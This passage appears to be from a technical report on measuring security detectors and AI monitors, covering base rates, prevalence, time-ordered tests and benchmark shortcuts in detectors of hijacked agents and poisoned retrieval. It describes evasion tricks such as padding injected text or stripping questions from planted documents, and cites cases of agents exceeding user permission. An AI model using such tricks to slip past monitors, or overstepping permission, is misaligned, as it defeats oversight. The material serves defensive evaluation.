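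These tests did not include an adversary trying to mislead the sampling. An attacker who knows how a detector works will aim for a low score, where the sampling rate is lowest. The experiments also assumed that the datasets' labels were correct. When labels are few and weights are large, one wrong label can make the estimate badly wrong. In the table of strata, each session checked in the lowest stratum represents 200 sessions. If an analyst mistakes one of these checked sessions for an attack, estimated recall falls from 84% to 27%. A second analyst should therefore confirm any attack found among low-scoring items.

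### Injected attacks

Staff or outside testers can carry out attacks on the live network, or add recordings of attacks to the traffic, and count how many the detector flags. Because they know which events are the injected attacks, they don't have to search for misses. As in a test of analysts, the margin of error depends on the number of attacks.

That margin reflects only chance. The measured recall is valid for real attacks if the injected ones are equally hard to detect, which depends partly on the mix of attack types. Suppose a detector catches 95% of password attacks and 30% of data thefts. If 80% of the injected attacks are password attacks and the rest are data thefts, measured recall is 82%. If only 40% of real attacks are password attacks, true recall is 56%. When testers report recall for each type, operators can calculate recall for their own mix. Testers may also choose injected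 attacks from the same descriptions of known attacks that the rule writers use, which makes the detector look better than it is.

Injected attacks can also differ from real traffic in ways unrelated to the attack. Pendlebury and colleagues describe this problem in malware research, where harmless and malicious apps often come from different sources and periods. A detector can then do well by recognising the newer, harmless apps, for example by their use of functions that didn't exist when the malware was written. Attacks recorded in a laboratory may have similar giveaways, such as unusual machine names or timings. Arp and colleagues call such patterns spurious correlations. Running the attacks from ordinary machines on the live network avoids some of them.

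When a detector is tested on well-known attacks, a bad result is more informative than a good one. A detector that misses half of them will probably miss many real attacks too, but one that catches them all may still miss an attacker who has studied it.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

The flag rate f combines correct and false alerts:

f = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving this for the prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

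π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the original million-session example, recall is 90%, the false-positive rate is 1% and the flag rate is 1.0089%. The estimated prevalence is therefore (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.01%. This equals the true prevalence because the example's error rates are known exactly.

A tiny error in the false-positive rate ruins the result:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated attacks in a million sessions |
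|---|---|
| 0.99% | 212 |
| 1.00% | 100 |
| 1.01% | −12 |

Nearly all the alerts are false, and the formula estimates the number of attacks from the small remainder. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.001 percentage points, a tester would need about 380 million sessions known to be harmless. Even knowing the rate exactly wouldn't be enough to estimate the attacks in a single day's traffic, because chance alone can move the number of false alarms up or down by nearly 200, about twice the number of attacks.

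The correction works much better when the false-positive rate is well below the prevalence. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the same detector would raise about 90 correct alerts and 10 false ones. Someone who wrongly believed this rate was twice as high would still estimate 89 attacks, compared with the true number of 100.

When most alerts are false alarms, the operator should estimate the total number of attacks by reviewing the alerts and dividing the number of confirmed attacks by the recall. In the example, 90 / 0.9 gives 100 attacks. This method doesn't need the false-positive rate, but it does depend on recall. If recall were really 45%, the same 90 confirmed attacks would imply a total of 200.

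Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, faced a similar problem when they used language models to sort 6,639 security and harm incidents involving AI into 20 categories. Precision ranged from 93% in some categories to 13% in another, so they corrected the counts for precision and recall. One category had only a single precision check, and the 90% interval for its precision ran from 3% to 78%. They had not measured recall for harm reports in 16 categories, so they assumed it was about 1%, which multiplies a count roughly a hundredfold. They report wide ranges for these categories, and some of the categories could move ten or more places in the ranking.

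### Testing on the future

All these measurements describe a detector at one time, but attacks and harmless activity both change. Many researchers nevertheless test with cross-validation, which splits the data at random into, say, ten parts and tests the detector on each part after training it on the other nine. The detector then learns from items newer than those it has to judge. This is an example of what Arp and colleagues call data snooping, the use of information that wouldn't be available in practice.

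Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test. All training items must be older than all test items, the harmless and malicious items must come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test must match its share in the world. They applied them to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, using two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. The F1 scores were:

| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
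|---|---|---|
| 90% malware, random split | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 90% malware, trained on 2014 and tested on 2015–16 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 10% malware, random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% malware, trained on 2014 and tested on 2015–16 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The share of malware is the same in training and testing. A 90% share hides most of the effect of time order, because a detector that flagged every app in that test would have an F1 of 0.95. Only the tests with a realistic share show how badly the detectors handled newer apps.

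The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps, training detectors on those from 2014 and testing them on those from the following four years. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 with a random split to 0.47, and the F1 of DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, fell from 0.84 to 0.36. The neural network had done better than Drebin in the earlier two-year test, so the ranking may depend on how long the test lasts. A company would normally retrain its detector more than once in four years, so its F1 would probably fall less than this. Testing each month separately, as both studies did, shows how soon retraining is necessary.

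Time order is harder to guarantee when a detector uses a large language model, because the model's training data may include the test items. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research involving language models, judged such leakage likely in more than a fifth of the papers it examined, though without explicit evidence. Every paper had at least one pitfall that was fully or partly present, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of their pitfalls.

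The right share of attacks in a test set depends on the application. Estimates for Android malware ranged from 6% to 18.8%, so Pendlebury and colleagues used 10%, but Kan and colleagues warn against treating that figure as universal. For intrusions, 10% would be far too high. If 1 in 10,000 items is an attack, a test set with 1,000 attacks would need about ten million harmless items. It is usually more practical to measure recall and the false-positive rate on separate samples from the same period, then calculate precision from those rates and the prevalence.

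### Reporting a range of precision

Suppose a test produces 30 false alarms in 300,000 harmless sessions, and the detector catches 80 of 100 injected attacks. The false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.4 in 10,000, and recall is between about 72% and 88%. The tester can then calculate precision for several prevalences:

| Prevalence | Alerts per million sessions | Precision | Range from errors in both rates |
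|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 108 | 7% | 5% to 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 180 | 44% | 34% to 57% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 89% | 83% to 93% |

Each range in the last column runs from the result with the lowest recall and highest false-positive rate to the result with the highest recall and lowest false-positive rate. Uncertainty about prevalence matters far more here than chance errors in the test. Readers of a report that gave only the middle row would expect nearly half of the alerts to be real, when the share could be one in 14. The tester should also state the unit of analysis, the period the sessions come from and the kinds of attack injected, because the ranges don't account for changes in any of these.

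Once the detector is running, the operator can narrow the range of estimates. Suppose it raises 200 alerts in 1.8 million sessions and analysts find that 20 are real attacks. Precision is then 10%, and the false-positive rate is about 1 in 10,000, which matches the test. If recall is 80%, the 20 confirmed attacks imply about 25 in all, or 1.4 per 100,000 sessions, and the detector missed about 5. If recall is only 40%, there were about 50 attacks and it missed 30. The alerts would look the same in both cases, so the operator still has to search for missed attacks.

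## Whether sample-level tests of AI monitors mislead in the same way

Developers usually test AI monitors on a labelled set of prompts or agent traces. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email client or a payment service, and a trace records what it did in one session. An operator considering a monitor needs to know whether a good score on such a test predicts what share of its alerts will be real when attacks are rare.

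Attack-rich tests inflate precision and F1 for AI monitors just as they do for intrusion detectors. In both cases, the remedy is to recalculate precision from the true- and false-positive rates. It is harder to establish whether those rates hold outside the benchmark, because no formula can correct for real attacks or harmless traffic that differ from those in the test.

Accuracy can mislead when a test contains few harmful items. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to predict whether an agent's actions would break a safety rule. The models could be fairly accurate overall and still miss many risky actions, because most actions were harmless.

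### An audit of eleven evaluations

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* examines how researchers test detectors for attacks that hide instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent then follows those instructions instead of doing what its user asked.

The researchers found eleven studies of detectors that look for signs of such hijacking, or of other anomalies, in agent traces. In test sets that also included normal traces, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. None of the studies varied this share. Eight reported an F1 score, but only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, such as AUROC. Six didn't test on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five did so only partially. Only one study tested detection against attackers who adapt to the detector.

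The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some studies. Nobody has a good estimate of how often real agents are hijacked, but the rate is probably below one session in six, since an organisation that lost control of its agents that often would presumably stop using them.

### The same detectors with fewer attacks

The researchers then ran their own tests, mostly on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic traces from areas such as email, banking and medicine. Their main test set had 831 attacks and 825 harmless traces. Of the harmless traces, 225 were hard negatives, which closely resemble attacks.

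One detector was a logistic regression that used counts of the tools the agent had called and ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps. Another was a small neural network that processed the tool calls in order. The researchers trained both on other AgentDrift traces and set their thresholds to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data.

They also tested Meta's monitor AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions pursues a goal that the user didn't set, and flags the trace if the answer is yes for any action. The researchers ran it with two language models, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and the commercial Claude Sonnet 5.5.

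The F1 scores below follow from the published rates:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 on the test set | F1 if 2% are attacks | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.79 | 0.35 | 23.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.79 | 0.14 | 7.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 7.3% |
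| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 5.4% |

On the test set, about 80% of the logistic regression's alerts were real. At a prevalence of 2%, it would flag about 203 of every 1,000 sessions, and only 7.6% of those alerts would be real, or one for every 12.2 false ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only 0.4% would be real. The researchers chose 2% as an illustration, and their test set was too small to support estimates much below 1%.

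Prevalence also changes which detector has the best F1. AlignmentCheck with Llama comes first on the test set, but at 2% prevalence the neural network's F1 is more than twice that of any other detector in the table. Ranking by AUROC would put the neural network first in both cases. An operator might still prefer AlignmentCheck, because the neural network misses almost a third of attacks.

Precision depends about as much on the kind of harmless trace as on the prevalence of attacks. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless traces and 38.7% of hard negatives. With attacks at 2% of traffic, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless traces were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. With only ordinary harmless traces, attacks would have to be more than three times rarer to lower precision as much.

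To correct for this, a reader needs a separate false-positive rate for each kind of harmless trace and an estimate of how common each kind is in real traffic. The benchmark could overstate or understate the detector's performance. Hard negatives made up 27% of its harmless traces, and if they are less common in practice, the detector would do better than the 7.6% measured.

### A false-positive limit of 10%

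*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) rejects F1 because it depends on the share of harmful traces, which is far higher in a benchmark than in real use. It instead reports recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. The paper caps this rate because an operator's review capacity determines how much harmless traffic a monitor can flag.

Their benchmark has about 6,200 traces and covers two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful request into steps that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool, as in the hijackings described above. The benchmark includes 1,165 decomposition traces, about half of them harmless, and another 582 in which harmful steps alternate with unrelated harmless ones. The rest are 2,828 injection traces and 1,644 traces in which the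 agent refuses a harmful request.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a sound way to compare monitors, but 10% is a very loose limit. At a prevalence of 0.1%, even a monitor that caught every attack would have a precision of only about 1%:

precision = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0099

A service with a million sessions a day would get 99,900 false alarms every day and would need about 3,100 analysts to read them at 15 minutes each. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.1%, a hundredth of the 10% limit.

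Pramod and colleagues describe a rate of 10% as a loose limit, at which most of their monitors have a usable threshold. They don't claim that operators could work with that rate. At a limit of 2%, their main monitoring prompts had no usable threshold in five of six tests with the language model Gemma 4.

This happens because many traces get the same score. The monitors rate each message from 1 to 10, usually by averaging five answers, and use a trace's highest rating to decide whether to flag it. If too many harmless traces receive a 10, no threshold can keep false alarms within the limit. Chegini and colleagues found the same problem with scores based on stated confidence.

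Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each trace a single whole-number score, which limited the choice of thresholds. On decomposition attacks, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless traces, which was over the limit. The only alternative, 10, flagged no harmless traces but caught just 55% of attacks. The monitor's AUROC of about 0.95 did not reflect this limitation. Haiku was also evaluated on only a quarter of the benchmark, with about 130 harmless traces, so by the rule of three its false-positive rate at a threshold of 10 could still be over 2%.

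Ties can also reveal a faulty test. When Pramod and colleagues ran another model, Qwen3.6, with its default settings, it reached its output limit while still reasoning, before it gave a score, so the software recorded the lowest possible score. One monitor's AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, and the number of distinct scores it produced fell from 303 to 10. The researchers recommend reporting the number of distinct scores beside AUROC, as a check that requires no extra work.

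With only 525 harmless decomposition traces and 853 harmless injection traces, the benchmark is too small to test much stricter false-positive limits. A monitor that raised no false alarms on either set could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.6% on decomposition traces and 0.35% on injection traces.

### Harmless traces that contain an attack

Every injection trace in the Oxford benchmark contains a malicious instruction, but in the harmless traces the agent ignores it. A monitor can therefore do well on this test only by judging what the agent did.

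In one prompt, the researchers told the monitor to read the whole conversation and judge whether the tasks in it were malicious. With Gemma 4, AUROC was 0.960 on decomposition attacks but 0.521 on injections, barely better than chance, and the lowest possible false-positive rate on injections was 63%. In a second prompt, they gave the monitor the same conversation but told it to judge only the agent's latest action. AUROC was then 0.952 on decomposition attacks and 0.985 on injections, and the monitor caught 99.7% of the injections within the 10% limit.

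The first prompt might produce fewer false alarms in practice than on this test, because most harmless sessions contain no malicious instruction. An operator might also want to know about an instruction that the agent ignored, which an operations centre would call a failed attack. Whether such an alert counts as false depends on the monitor's purpose.

The traces with refusals raise the same issue. Each begins like a harmful trace, but the agent later declines to continue. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the prompts that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these traces on most of the models tested, even though their thresholds let them flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless traces. This is a serious error if the monitor is supposed to stop harmful actions, since the agent had already stopped, but much less serious if the operator wants to find users attempting misuse.

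These results also depend heavily on one language model. Gemma 4 generated all the agents' messages, simulated every tool, and was one of the main monitors. The prompts ranked in a broadly similar order when other models were the monitors, but every monitor was given the same synthetic traces, which may share patterns that real traffic lacks.

### Shortcuts in the benchmark

A detector can do well on a benchmark by learning how the benchmark's developers made the data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* checked for this by training detectors on AgentDrift and testing them on AgentDojo, which has recorded runs of five language models in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. The test used 2,294 hijacked traces and 392 harmless ones. Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52.

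One of these detectors checked only which words and word pairs appeared in a trace. It had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo. When it was trained on AgentDojo instead and tested there on different user tasks, its AUROC was 0.996, so AgentDojo was not too hard for it.

The wording of the traces explains these results. In AgentDrift's training data, "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless traces but in fewer than 5% of attacks. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attackers' messages appeared in 99.6% of hijacked traces and in no harmless ones. A rule that looked only for those phrases would have an AUROC of 0.998, but it would also flag nearly 95% of the traces where the attack failed.

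Recalculating precision for a lower attack rate does not expose such a shortcut. The word-based detector flagged none of AgentDrift's 825 harmless test traces, which implies a precision of at least 77% at a 2% attack rate. With the same threshold, it flagged no AgentDojo traces, hijacked or not.

Attackers can also manipulate some cues that detectors learn. Several detectors relied on the length of the text that tools returned, because this text tended to be shorter in AgentDrift's attacks. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each injected text, the logistic regression's recall fell from 77% to 3%, and the neural network's fell from 68% to 0%. They did not check whether the longer texts would still hijack an agent.

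It is uncertain why the trained detectors failed to transfer between benchmarks, because AgentDrift and AgentDojo have different tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful hijacking, and the study tested transfer in only one direction. The researchers built these detectors themselves, so the results don't show that the published detectors they audited would fail in the same way.

### Removing one shortcut at a time

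In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) isolate the effect of single shortcuts. They study systems in which a language model answers questions using documents retrieved from a collection. An attacker can plant documents with false information in the collection, and filters are meant to remove them before the model reads them.

A widely used attack called PoisonedRAG begins each planted document with the exact question whose answer it is meant to corrupt. The researchers deleted that question from the attack's published documents and changed nothing else. The search still found 93% of the documents, but the AUROC of the researchers' reimplementation of RAGuard, a published filter, fell from 0.953 to 0.758. At a false-positive rate of about 6%, the share of planted documents it missed rose from 19% to 76%.

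A second experiment changed only the length of planted medical documents. They were shorter than genuine ones, so the researchers padded them with shuffled words. Their own filter had caught every planted document before the padding. Afterwards its AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the planted documents at its existing threshold. A new threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would have reduced the misses to 32%. The filter had kept most of its ability to rank documents, but the scores had shifted so far that the old threshold no longer worked.

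Neither AUROC nor a correction for prevalence can reveal this failure, because the change is in recall. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of such filters, and 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the filter uses.

The size of the effect varied greatly between filters. A different model trained on the same features as the researchers' own model still caught every padded document. When the researchers ran the original code of the filter TrustRAG, it removed 99.6% of planted documents with the question and 98.0% of those without it. TrustRAG looks for groups of similar documents, and PoisonedRAG plants five similar documents for each question, so this filter may depend on a different shortcut. The tests used only 40 questions for each combination of attack and collection.

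### A monitor that transfers but still raises false alarms

AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo than the detectors trained on AgentDrift, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. It isn't given the text that tools return, so its scores can't depend on the attackers' fixed phrases. The researchers think this may be why it transfers, although their experiment can't confirm it.

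A high AUROC again did not guarantee useful alerts. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of hijacked traces and 17.3% of harmless ones, so at a 2% attack rate only 9.6% of its alerts would be real. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked traces and 3.8% of harmless ones, so 32.0% of its alerts would be real at the same attack rate. At a 0.1% attack rate, the share of real alerts would be about 0.5% with Llama and 2.3% with Claude.

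The Claude result is the better of the two, but it also shows that a false-positive rate measured on one set of traces can be a poor guide to the rate on another. The same monitor with the same prompt flagged 3.8% of harmless traces in AgentDojo and 31.3% in AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, an operator who had seen only the AgentDojo figure would expect about one alert in three to be real, but on traffic like AgentDrift's, only one in 19 would be.

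The 3.8% false-positive rate is uncertain because it is based on only about 15 false alarms. The 95% interval for precision runs from 20% to 59%. Some of the false alarms came from Claude refusing to give a judgement, which the software treats as a flag. Without the refusals, the rate was 2.8%.

Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate AlignmentCheck, so AlignmentCheck's prompt may suit that benchmark unusually well. But the researchers left out the second filter in Meta's full security system, and neither of the language models they used was Meta's default. The results therefore apply to the prompt with these two models and may not hold for the full system with its default model.

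### Benchmarks as comparisons

Developers can reasonably reply that benchmarks are for comparing detectors, not for predicting what will be in an analyst's alert queue. A high share of attacks helps with that comparison, because a test at a realistic prevalence would need an enormous number of harmless traces. If one detector catches at least as many attacks as another at every false-positive rate, it is at least as good at every prevalence, provided that both detectors' detection and false-positive rates stay the same in deployment.

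This is a good defence of attack-rich test sets, but a weaker one of the scores that developers usually report. The results on AgentDrift show that the ranking by F1 can change when only the prevalence of attacks changes. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate avoids that problem, but the monitor with the highest recall at 10% may not have the highest at 0.1%, where an operator might have to run it.

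Rankings can also change when the traffic does. In another experiment for *What Standard Evaluations Hide*, the researchers replaced the names of some or all tools in the test traces, so that the detectors no longer recognised them. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | All tools familiar | No tools familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Logistic regression with tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 |
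| Logistic regression with behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The order reversed completely, starting when about half of the tool calls were unfamiliar. The neural network had a special input for unknown tools, but its training data contained no unknown tools, so it was never trained to use that input. Its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%.

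That remedy suggests that a correctable fault in training caused the reversal. It is also unclear how common such reversals are, because a similar test on AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the two logistic regressions. Still, a developer who had compared these detectors only on familiar tools would have chosen the one that failed worst on new tools. The Oxford results include a similar reversal, in which the prompt with the higher AUROC on decomposition attacks was nearly useless on injections.

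A benchmark comparison is most convincing when the same detector performs best on several test sets that differ in their harmless traces and in how the attacks were constructed. Even then, an operator deciding whether to deploy any monitor needs to know how many false alarms the best one will raise, because it may still produce more alerts than the staff can read.

Operators can get that number by running the monitor on their own traffic without acting on its alerts. Adjusting the threshold until the alert rate looks right is easier but can hide a loss of recall. The researchers tried this adjustment on areas of work that the detectors had not seen in training, using 200 unlabelled traces to restore each detector's earlier alert rate. The logistic regression's false-positive rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%. But when they repeated the adjustment for a 2% attack rate, the neural network caught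 only 12–27% of attacks.

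## How AI monitoring works across sessions, accounts and review stages

An AI agent can take hundreds of steps in a session, and a customer can run thousands of sessions. A monitor that rarely flags a harmless step may therefore flag many harmless sessions. Its alerts usually go through further checks before anyone stops an attack, and each check can wrongly dismiss some alerts about real attacks.

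### From steps to sessions

Suppose a monitor checks every action an agent takes, and one flag is enough to flag the whole session. If the monitor wrongly flags a harmless step with probability p, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless n-step sessions that it flags is:

session false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| False-positive rate per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
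|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

To flag only 1% of harmless 200-step sessions, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.005% per step.

False alarms are rarely independent, since one harmless script can set off the monitor every time it runs. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, 200-step sessions average 0.2 false alarms each. About 18% of sessions would have at least one if false alarms were independent, but only 2% would if the affected sessions averaged ten each. The per-step rate is the same in both cases, so an operator has to count flagged sessions to know how many are affected.

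Attackers also give the monitor more than one chance to catch them. If an attack takes five harmful steps and the monitor has a 50% chance of flagging each, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one, provided its errors are independent. But if it misses a step because it doesn't recognise a tool, it will probably miss the next step with that tool too, and its chance of flagging at least one step may be little better than 50%.

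### Misuse that no single message reveals

Some actions can't be judged without context. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses. The same command can be legitimate against one machine and forbidden against another, depending on what the client has agreed to. The researchers asked eight language models to approve or reject each action before the agent carried it out. Seven of the eight caught almost no violations when they saw only a set of general rules and the proposed action. When the models could also read the user's request, they caught between 60% and 94% of violations.

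Decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, require even more context. Pramod and colleagues compared two monitors that both judged the agent's latest action. The monitor that saw only the current message caught 78% of these attacks, and the one that saw the whole conversation caught 94%. Both stayed within the benchmark's 10% limit on false positives. The 78% rate is surprisingly high for attacks meant to look innocent at each step, and suggests that many of the agent's actions revealed the harmful purpose.

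Every attack in that benchmark fits into one session, but a patient attacker could spread the requests over weeks. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers send a certain kind of request twice as often as other people, one such request raises the probability that an account is an attacker's from 0.01% to 0.02%, which is too low to investigate. After ten such requests the probability is about 9%, and after 14 it is 62%. This calculation assumes that the requests are independent, and its result would be far too high for a chemistry teacher who often asks similar questions. If the attacker sends one request from each of 14 accounts, every account stays at 0.02% unless the operator can link them.

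Giving a monitor a longer history is not always enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were simply given more history missed the task, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

An account-level monitor also has to take into account how many flags an account has, how serious they are and whether they are related, rather than alerting on every account with a flag. At the flag rate of 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported for live traffic, about 39% of harmless accounts would have at least one flag after 1,000 exchanges if errors were independent.

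### Whether a flag comes at the right time

A monitor that detects data theft only after the data has gone can help an investigation but can't prevent the loss. Pramod and colleagues therefore score both whether a monitor flags a session and when it first does so. Their *harm window* runs from the agent's first commitment to doing anything harmful to the action that achieves the attacker's goal. In one of their examples, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag anywhere from message 25 to message 68 counts as on time, while a flag at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

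The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, at false-positive rates of up to 10%. The researchers chose the best threshold for each column separately.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition attacks caught | First flag in the window | Injection attacks caught | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
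| Whole conversation; the tasks as a whole | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold | – |
| Quotes that a first model picks out; the agent's action | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Early flags account for nearly all of the gap on decomposition attacks. The monitor that judged the tasks as a whole often flagged the user's message just before the agent committed to anything. The researchers read 21 early flags, which often concerned preparatory steps. In all but one case, the conversation up to that point already contained something harmful. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the share in the window by 14 to 27 percentage points for the monitors they compared.

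How bad an early flag is depends on what happens next. An early flag helps an analyst who is choosing which sessions to read. But if the flag automatically stops the session, it cuts off a user before the agent has done any harm, and the agent might have refused the harmful step on its own. A single score for the harm window hides this difference, so it is better to report early, timely and late flags separately, as the researchers also do.

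The exact start of the window is uncertain too. Language models decided where it opened in decomposition attacks, and two models that labelled the same 40 traces picked the same message in only 67.5% of them. The thresholds also came from the test data. When they were chosen on separate data, the share of timely flags on decomposition attacks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

### Two classifiers in sequence

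When a cheap classifier screens traffic for a more expensive one, both must flag an item to raise an alert:

combined recall = first classifier's recall × second's recall on the attacks the first flagged

combined false-positive rate = first classifier's rate × second's rate on the harmless items the first flagged

It is tempting to use the second classifier's ordinary error rates in these formulas, but that is correct only if the two make independent errors. Suppose that the first catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless sessions, and that the second, tested separately on all traffic, catches 90% and flags 2%. With 100 attacks in a million sessions, the results are:

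| | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier only | 95% | 5% | 50,090 | 0.2% |
| Both, independent errors | 85.5% | 0.1% | 1,085 | 7.9% |
| Both, errors partly shared | 87.4% | 1% | 10,086 | 0.9% |
| Both, second flags only what the first also flags | 90% | 2% | 20,088 | 0.4% |

Shared errors change recall by a few percentage points at most, because each classifier catches most attacks. But they can raise the number of false alarms twentyfold, because the second classifier is likely to wrongly flag the same harmless sessions as the first, especially if both process the same text.

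The difference matters most at the third stage, when people read the alerts. If the errors are independent, 34 analysts spending 15 minutes on each alert could read all 1,085 expected alerts. They would catch about 68 attacks if they recognise 80% of those they read. If the errors are partly shared and 10,086 alerts arrive, the same team could read about one in nine, and would catch seven or eight attacks if they chose alerts at random.

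Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured rates for such a sequence. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, classifiers decide instead. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model examines the same input again, but reasons before deciding.

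| | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by employees' agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic ran both stages on the same actions, so these figures already include any shared errors and don't require assuming that the stages err independently.

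If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 17% of blocks would be correct. If it is one in 10,000, about 2% would be.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In each case, an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had allowed. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

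Other tests can give very different rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of a stress test, reports that auto mode let through 81% of actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 19.8% of actions that stayed within it.

### When the classifier blocks and nobody reviews

Anthropic built auto mode because human approval was not working well. Users accepted 93% of requests, and some stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. With automatic blocking, false alarms take up no analyst time but burden the user.

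In auto mode, a wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent receives a reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. If an agent attempts a million harmless actions, a false-positive rate of 0.4% produces 4,000 wrong blocks. At ten seconds each, they add about 11 hours of delay. Having people review the same alerts at 15 minutes each would take 1,000 hours. A wrong block does much more harm when there is no alternative, such as when a researcher doesn't get an answer.

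After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. This limit improves security by restricting how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time, and with unlimited attempts one would almost certainly succeed eventually. Harmless sessions could also reach the limit, because the classifier may wrongly refuse the agent's second attempt for the same reason as its first.

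Small per-action false-positive rates also add up over a session. If errors are independent, a classifier with a 0.4% false-positive rate would wrongly block at least one action in 55% of harmless sessions with 200 classified actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a refusal in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing down legitimate tasks, but the same false-positive rate would produce refusals in 10% of entirely harmless sessions with only 26 classified actions. Readers would need to know how many of the refusals were correct to tell useful work from false alarms.

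### Choosing between two operating points

ScopeJudge shows how much an operator pays for a little more recall. The benchmark contains 4,897 actions from 100 agent sessions, and five professional penetration testers judged each action. By majority vote, 7.7% exceeded the agent's permission. Caldwell and colleagues recommend one configuration for operators who want to limit costs and another for those who can't afford a miss:

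| | GLM-5.2, reading the request and earlier actions | Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the request |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87% | 94% |
| Precision | 50% | 39% |
| Share of all actions flagged | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| False-positive rate (calculated from the above) | 7.2% | 12.5% |

On these 4,897 actions, the second configuration catches about 26 more violations and raises about 240 more false alarms, or about nine for each additional catch. It is the better choice if a missed violation is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

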